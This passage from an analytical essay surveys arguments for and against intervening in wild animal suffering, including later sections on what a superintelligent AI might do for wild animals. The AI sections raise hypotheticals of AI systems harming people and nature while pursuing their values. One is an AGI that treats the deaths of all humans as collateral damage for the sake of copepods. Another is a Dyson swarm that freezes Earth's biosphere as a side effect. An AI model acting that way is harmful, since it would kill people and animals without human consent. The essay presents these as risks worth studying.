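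A third commenter thought that effects on soil animals and microorganisms might outweigh everything else. Katz generally answers that such effects will be a mixture of good and bad, while the benefit to the deer is nearly certain. That is reasonable if it is acceptable to set aside effects people cannot predict, but Graham's argument leaves open whether it is.

### Is life worth living before anyone does the sums?

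An intervention could reduce suffering as planned and still destroy something worth keeping. In *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, Jordan worried that scientists would do rigorous research for a few decades and then conclude that most animals would be better off dead. He expected researchers to count only the suffering, because he thought it was fairly easy to measure but probably impossible to determine what makes an animal's life worth living.

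Jordan said he would object to wiping out animals however convincing the research was. He compared this to another species deciding that human lives were net negative and choosing "the simplest solution", which he would oppose even if that species had plenty of evidence. Unlike Plant's aliens, who left out the good parts of human life, this species might have counted everything correctly, but Jordan doesn't think that would give it the right to act.

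Jordan explained that many of his beliefs rested on the idea that life is worth living, and that at some point something had to be beyond debate. He quoted the writer G. K. Chesterton's claim that a person feels "a loyalty long before he has any admiration" for the world. But he admitted that opposing research because he might dislike its conclusions was "blatant science denialism".

Someone who had worked in the field asked Rowe what he would do if most wild animals would be better off not existing. The questioner said this seemed likely to be true of animals on factory farms, and that many wild animals had lives at least that bad. Rowe replied that his research had persuaded him that many more wild animals have good lives than he once thought, partly because a short life may feel longer to the animal living it. He added that even a negative utilitarian should have enough doubts to be very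 hesitant about doing something irreversible. He also pointed out that cities, roads and pesticides already change animals' lives on a huge scale, without anyone considering the animals.

By the end, Jordan said he was happy to destroy the world to replace it with something better, as long as people did it incrementally. He still opposed destroying it just to stop anyone from suffering, but because of the replies, he no longer thought the field was heading that way. The replies did much less to answer his comparison, since nobody who replied explained why one species should accept another's judgment about whether it should exist.

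### What do the animals want?

Schönberg argues that insects clearly show a preference to live, and that people don't normally think of killing healthy individuals as helping them. Tomasik answers on Reducing Suffering that animals don't consent to being born either. He thinks an animal in a predator's jaws would probably wish it had never been born, if it had the concepts to do so.

Both of them are guessing. An insect that flees is avoiding danger, but this doesn't show that it has any view about its future. If it does prefer to live, that is a reason not to spray insects or clear an occupied forest. It isn't a reason to oppose contraception, which Schönberg supports, because only animals that already exist can prefer to live.

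### Extinction and the risk of being wrong

Schönberg thinks it is virtually impossible to reduce insect populations on a large scale without causing extinctions, which are irreversible. In *Persistence and reversibility*, a report for Wild Animal Initiative, Eckerström Liedholm (2019) also treats extinctions as something to avoid and considers how people's knowledge and values may change.

Schönberg wrote that before killing animals for their own good, people "had better be absolutely certain" that the animals' lives aren't worth living. A commenter gave an example in which a year of an invertebrate's life has a 99% chance of being worth −1 and a 1% chance of being worth +1, so its expected value is −0.98. The commenter asked whether Schönberg would still oppose reducing the population because of the 1% chance, and if not, how certain he would need to be. Schönberg called these nice questions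 for a philosophy class and said that nobody could obtain such numbers without solving the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes produce experience at all.

This avoids the question. If people must be certain before they intervene, they must allow almost any amount of probable suffering to continue. But Schönberg could have given a better answer. Suppose that removing the animals is permanent, and that one more year of research would settle whether their lives are good. For each animal in a stable population, waiting that year has an expected value of −0.98. But there is a 1% chance that the lives are good, and then keeping the population would add +1 per animal for every later year it lasts. Waiting is better if the population would last more than 98 years after the research ends, because 0.01 × 98 = 0.98.

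So there can be a strong case for delay even when lives are 99% likely to be bad. But this depends on whether research can settle the question. If Schönberg is right that researchers would first have to solve the hard problem of consciousness, waiting might just mean more suffering. The commenter who invented the example put the chance of bad lives at about 50%, and also preferred research to changing the population.

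In the discussion of *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, one person complained that critics talk as if wrongly believing animals have bad lives were a worse mistake than wrongly believing they have good ones. Another suggested that this might be because it is harder to bring a species back than to eliminate it. Irreversibility is a fair reason to treat extinction differently, but it doesn't justify treating the two mistakes differently in general, because animals that suffer while people wait cannot get their lives back either. Schönberg accepted that both beliefs carry real risks, though he feared that industries would use the idea of net negative lives to excuse destroying habitats.

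### Does nature have value of its own?

Some environmentalists value wild nature or species for their own sake. Delon and Purves point out that, on some of these views, human interference necessarily reduces that value, so editing an animal's genes would be a loss even if the animal were happier.

In *Against Nature*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that only individuals matter, because species and ecosystems don't experience anything. He imagines an orchestra that makes beautiful music by torturing animals, and says nobody should preserve it for the music, even if it were natural. He also thinks it would be ridiculous to call beetles in a cave less valuable because their species lives elsewhere too, even though they would then add less to the world's biodiversity.

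The orchestra example is persuasive because it assumes that nearly every animal in nature is in torment, and it is much less persuasive if many animals have good lives. It also shows only that nature's value isn't worth so much suffering, not that nature has no value. In *Born to Be Wild*, Walker asks opponents of intervention whether wildness has absolute priority over suffering. If they say yes, no amount of suffering could justify interfering, but if they say no, enough suffering could, and they have to argue about how much there is.

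Commenters on *Against Nature* mostly defended nature without claiming that it has value of its own. One argued that irreversible decisions need stronger evidence, and imagined an "adolescent Martian" who surveys Earth for five minutes, decides that humans look miserable and wipes them out for their own good. A trained ecologist said that ecosystems make people happy, that diverse ones are more stable, and that an endangered toad might contain a cure for leukaemia. The ecologist also said that after people killed Yellowstone's wolves, elk ate so much of the vegetation that other animals starved. Delon and Purves consider the effect of wolves on total suffering highly contentious.

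A LessWrong commenter on *Wild animal suffering is the worst thing in the world* wondered whether its author was depressed and recommended trying dancing and homemade desserts before recalculating whether life is good. The commenter was defending life in general, while Carlsmith's idea of "green" comes closer to a defence of nature.

### The dispute over rewilding

Bentham's Bulldog also opposes rewilding, which means returning farmland or logged land to nature. He estimates that a square foot of land contains about 750 insects, or 20.9 billion per square mile. If each lives for two weeks, roughly 540 billion die there every year (he gives a slightly higher figure). He assumes that half of them would have lived there anyway and that an insect suffers 1% as intensely as a person. He concludes that each rewilded square mile produces as much pain every year as nearly 3 billion human deaths.

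Like the case for removing habitats, this result depends on the assumption that these lives are bad.

His better argument is that even if it is wrong to destroy nature, it doesn't follow that anyone has to bring it back. Leaving a disused field as it is need not kill any animals, and people could still rewild it later. The animals' preference to live and the permanence of extinction are therefore weak objections to leaving the field alone, unless a species needs the land to survive. Someone who wants to rewild it for the animals' sake has to argue that they will have good lives.

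An EA Forum member who favours protecting biodiversity replied that they wanted to preserve the variety of life, not to maximise the number of wild animals. Besides protecting natural land, they suggested seed banks, stored tissue samples and "insect zoos", where people would care for small populations and study what the insects want. Bentham's Bulldog was wary of the zoos because people might use them to argue for preserving nature. He was more willing to protect herbivores, since they eat plants that would otherwise support more insects.

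## Would a superintelligent AI remove the objections?

Much of the case against intervention rests on what people don't know and can't do. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, might know and do much more.

### The proposal

In the conference slides *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) proposes a "pan-species welfare state" run by AI. Drones, satellites, sensors and microscopic robots would monitor every cubic metre of the planet. AI would control the size of each population with contraceptive vaccines and adjustable gene drives instead of starvation and predation. It would treat sick animals and give every animal mild versions of genes such as SCN9A, which Pearce calls "the volume knob for pain". Predators would live apart from their prey and eat cultured meat until genetic engineers could turn them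 into plant eaters.

Pearce expects ecologists, bioethicists and much of the public to object that humans shouldn't play God. He answers that humans already intervene in nature on a massive scale, so their only choice is whether to be callous or benevolent gods. He would start with pilot projects in small, predator-free biospheres.

Tomasik's hope is vaguer. In an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, he wrote that the top priority should be ensuring that future human intelligence prevents wild animal suffering instead of multiplying it. He feared that people with advanced technology might, with little thought for the animals, take wildlife to other planets or simulate animals in enough detail that they could suffer.

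Plant, one of the critics, imagined something similar in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*. He described AI drones that would extend the work of park rangers by darting animals with vaccines or medicine for intestinal worms. People could also give a zebra opiates before lions killed it. He thought this might be a cost-effective way to increase happiness in the far future, once people had solved many other problems.

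Very few of the critics have written about AI directly. Plant wrote one paragraph about it. Carlsmith's essay is part of a series about AI, but it mentions wild animals only in passing. For the others, any claim about what a superintelligence would change is an inference from what they wrote about people.

### What could it find out?

If an AI could reliably forecast how lizards, plants and predators would respond to a gene drive, Delon and Purves's objection to large interventions would be much weaker. An AI that managed an ecosystem continuously could also correct its mistakes.

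A superintelligent AI could also combine measures. In the earlier example, vaccinating a herd of 1,000 deer caused more of them to starve. Suppose the AI also used contraception to cut births from 300 a year to 180. The herd would stay at 1,000, with 120 deaths a year from hunger and 60 from predators, the same as before the vaccine, and none from the disease. People could try this with one herd now, but doing it for thousands of species that eat one another would take far more knowledge than people have.

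Some of that knowledge may come slowly. Mal Graham, writing for Wild Animal Initiative, expects AI to speed up monitoring and modelling first. Satellites might track the health of smaller animals, and audio recorders might pick up their heartbeats. But AI can't yet take blood samples in the field or run the experiments needed to show that a measurement is a good indicator of welfare. Stress, for example, can increase with pleasure as well as with displeasure. For a while, AI may therefore be very good at building models but have almost no data on the most numerous animals, so its advice could be wrong even if it is sophisticated.

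Better robots would presumably solve that problem, but they might not solve Plant's, which is that no observation could settle how an animal's pains compare with its pleasures. Lee Wall, who has worked on aligning AI with animals' preferences, was more hopeful in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), a live discussion on the EA Forum. Wall argued that if welfare is a physical structure in an animal's brain, a powerful enough AI could work out exactly what to improve. The AI might still have to calibrate its understanding against the animal's behaviour, or against creatures whose preferences are clearer.

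Plant could reply that nobody has a way to check the calibration. Pearce raises a similar difficulty in his slides. He believes that digital computers can never be conscious, and he asks how such "zombies" could tell which animals are. If Tomasik is right that there is no fact about how pain compares with pleasure, a superintelligence would have no such fact to discover and would need to use someone's values.

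This matters less for some interventions than for others. Plant allowed that a person might know that being eaten is worse than eating grass without knowing how much worse. An AI would need to know little more than that to treat animals for parasitic worms while keeping their population steady. Pearce's redesigned animals would never feel anything bad, so nobody would have to weigh their pains against their pleasures. To justify removing animals, an AI would still have to judge their lives as a whole. If Plant is right, a more capable AI strengthens the case for improving animals' lives much more than the case for preventing those lives, though nobody on either side draws this conclusion.

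Greater knowledge wouldn't answer Jordan's objection either. He imagined another species judging that human lives were net negative. A superintelligence could make the same judgement, and people who accept its judgement about mice would have to explain why they needn't accept its judgement about themselves.

### Carlsmith on "green"

In *On green* (2024), Carlsmith uses the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering to describe different outlooks. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is associated with nature, tradition and letting things happen instead of controlling them. He thinks effective altruism is mostly white, blue and black, and rationalism blue and black. People in both communities can see green as a simple mistake that makes wild animal suffering seem acceptable. Carlsmith shares many of their criticisms of green but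 worries that they can no longer see anything it gets right.

He describes three ways in which people with the other outlooks might make sense of a green objection to remaking nature:

- **Too little knowledge.** People are overconfident about steering a system that is too complex to predict. Carlsmith's own example is remaking ecosystems to get rid of wild animal suffering.
- **Rights.** People who reshape nature may trample on the rights and interests of others.
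- **Too little power.** People should accept what they are too weak to change, just as they shouldn't waste effort on a perpetual motion machine.

Carlsmith thinks green includes all three concerns. A superintelligence would know and control far more than people do, but he doubts that this would make green obsolete. He suspects that people with that much power might need green's virtues "all the more". One of his examples is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once prevented an earthquake but lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

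He suggests that part of what the three readings miss is a kind of respect. He imagines someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber. This seems wrong to him, and he tries to work out why. The forest might contain the next vaccine, but he isn't thinking about vaccines when he looks up at the tree. Other people may love it, but that doesn't explain why they do. It may support many animals, but if that were the reason, he would have to consider whether their lives are good. He doesn't think the tree is conscious, and talk of its rights seems strained. He still feels that the person with the chainsaw lacks respect, though he admits he can't say clearly what this respect is.

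He also thinks people enjoy encountering things they don't fully control. His main example is love, since the person you love can surprise you, but he also mentions surfing and dancing with a partner. He asks where people would look for wildness if the world had been tamed. This is a fair question to put to Pearce, because an animal would hardly be wild if AI managed its genes, diet and fertility. But the loss would fall on people who enjoy wildness, and it is hard to see how their enjoyment could justify leaving an animal in agony.

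### Keeping what already exists

In an appendix, Carlsmith discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who taught at All Souls College, Oxford, and defended what he called "small-c conservatism". Cohen thought that if people could replace the college with a better one, they would have at least some reason to refuse, because the existing college is valuable and already there. Carlsmith sees something similar in the grief over Sudan, the last male northern white rhino, who died in 2018 and left two females. The mourners weren't equally sad about all the species that might have existed but never did.

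Cohen's view implies that a happier, redesigned savannah might not fully make up for the loss of the present one. But he saw no reason to preserve bad things, so someone who believes that a savannah consists mostly of misery could accept his view and still replace the savannah. Cohen also declined to say how strong the reason to preserve valuable things was. Carlsmith gives that reason some weight at most. He thinks people should often replace a valuable thing with a better one, once they have taken into account the uncertainty, the drawbacks of the change and people's attachment to the original.

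Carlsmith also worries that his respect for the redwood may be confused, because it seems to depend on arbitrary things like the tree's size and age. He adds that nature is no guide to how people should act. Some ants raid other colonies and raise the captured young as workers, and people shouldn't follow their example. Whatever people choose to do, including making styrofoam, is also part of nature. His best guess is that much of the future's value lies in radical change, and that the wrong sort of green "could lead us catastrophically astray".

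In a footnote, he suggests that green-minded people may refuse even to consider what they would do with unlimited knowledge and power. He wonders whether this refusal is partly wise, since human minds are so deeply adapted to not being in control. But anyone who had to decide what a superintelligence should do with wild animals would face something close to that question in real life.

### A hostile reader

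One LessWrong commenter's main thought on first reading Carlsmith's essay was "Screw Green", though they thanked him for describing so well something they disliked. After rereading it a year later, they suggested that green comes from oxytocin, a hormone associated with love for family and companions, whose effects they thought they were probably genetically unable to feel. In their account, evolution made babies and families appealing, and in some people the feeling has spread to trees or the whole universe. They didn't mind others valuing nature, but doubted that people without the feeling had anything to gain from green.

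Someone replied that people who understand only part of the world, and share it with other minds, are less likely to do damage if they respect things whose purpose they can't see. Another reader objected that this defends green as a means to knowledge and power, which isn't how green-minded people see it. The argument is also a poor defence against a superintelligence, which would understand much more of the world.

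The oxytocin theory doesn't refute green, though. Pity for a dying zebra probably also developed from feelings that helped people care for their families, and supporters of intervention don't dismiss that pity because of its origin. Carlsmith makes the related point that anyone who has values is trusting some part of what nature gave them.

### Would it want to help?

An AI that could help wild animals might not do so. In March 2026, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the main thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), one participant described the final vote as showing a slight majority against the statement and a lot of uncertainty. Much of the discussion was about farming,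 but some participants expected AI to make farms obsolete and thought wild animals mattered more. One of them said that a superintelligence reshaping nature was almost the only way for things to go well for wild animals.

In a post for the debate, Eckerström Liedholm estimated about a 30% chance that an AGI that was good for humans would also be good for animals. Such an AGI would probably have roughly the values of an average person today, and most people ignore suffering in the wild. If those values became permanent, concern for animals would stop growing. Katz put the chance at 20%. He thought an AGI that reasoned further from human values, removing biases and inconsistencies, would come to care more about animals, but he feared one that would just fix present values in place.

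Wall was particularly worried that an AI might permanently adopt the belief that natural systems are good as they are. Critics of intervention have reason to fear the opposite mistake, an AI that permanently adopts the belief that most wild lives are bad. Eckerström Liedholm also warned against building a strong utilitarian concern for animals into an AGI. An AGI that gave enough weight to copepods, tiny and extremely numerous crustaceans, might treat the deaths of all humans as minor collateral damage.

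Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering was more optimistic in the live discussion. Most people feel at least a little sad when they see hyenas eating a baby gazelle alive, and Stewart imagined them ordering an AGI to stop this while keeping the beauty of nature and the complexity of ecosystems. He admitted that the idea might be naive. Another participant, Jo, thought the problem was too niche for people to change their minds about deliberately. Jo added that good intentions might not help, because land use has affected animals far more than people's feelings about them have.

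### Other planets

Several participants feared that people who love nature would take it with them into space. Eckerström Liedholm noted that this risk is lopsided for anyone who gives extra weight to suffering, because an AI could at most eliminate the animals on Earth but could fill a very large number of planets with them. Jo guessed that an AGI hostile to humans had at most a 0.1% chance of spreading animals to other planets, and that a friendly one was at least ten times as likely to do it. Jo considered these figures tentative and didn't think anyone should base decisions on them.

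Graham wants researchers to find out which kinds of space travel are least likely to involve animals. Wild Animal Initiative's science director, for example, is more worried about settling Mars than Venus, because people would probably live on the surface of Mars but in stations in Venus's atmosphere, where they would have less use for live animals.

Most of the critics' objections don't apply to leaving Mars lifeless, because that isn't an intervention in nature. Someone who thinks people understand ecosystems too poorly to alter them on Earth has a similar reason not to build new ones elsewhere.

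Another argument is that a superintelligence serving human interests wouldn't fill the universe with wild animals, because people would rather use the resources for something else. Many people value nature, but they usually give it up when they want the land, which is why much less of it is untouched than 200 years ago. A future civilisation would probably spend most of its energy and matter on its own members. If it did, their happiness should outweigh any suffering left in the wild, because the civilisation would design its worlds for happiness, whereas nature produces suffering only incidentally.

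The argument works only if suffering doesn't count for much more than happiness. It also shows only that the total would be good, and many wild animals could still suffer. If a civilisation settled a billion planets and kept one in a million as a nature reserve, it would create a thousand new planets of wild animals. Even if the argument is right, it is bad news for environmentalists, because wild animal suffering would fall only as people used nature up.

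### Dismantling the biosphere

Drescher (2026) argues in *Welfare Biology and AI* that a superintelligence could make the earlier questions about wild animals moot. For energy, it might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Drescher uses a 2013 estimate by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart for materials over 31 years. They move most of the mass in the last four years, so sunlight on Earth hardly changes until year 28, but by the end almost none gets through. Plants stop growing, the surface freezes within months, and the oceans take centuries to freeze.

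In this scenario, the biosphere disappears as a side effect, presumably after a great deal of starvation, without anyone needing to decide that animals' lives are bad.

The machines could spare Earth by leaving a narrow band free of collectors, so that none ever passed between Earth and the sun. This would reduce the swarm's area by only about 0.004%. The resource argument is therefore much weaker for Earth than for distant planets, because even an AI with a very slight preference for keeping nature could accept that loss to keep it here. But the AI would have to maintain that preference, since broken collectors could drift into the gap.

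Drescher concludes that the outcome depends on the AI's values. An AI that aimed to minimise suffering might design ecosystems with long-lived animals, sparse plant growth and simple nervous systems. If it concluded that life in nature was net negative, it might choose to have no ecosystems.
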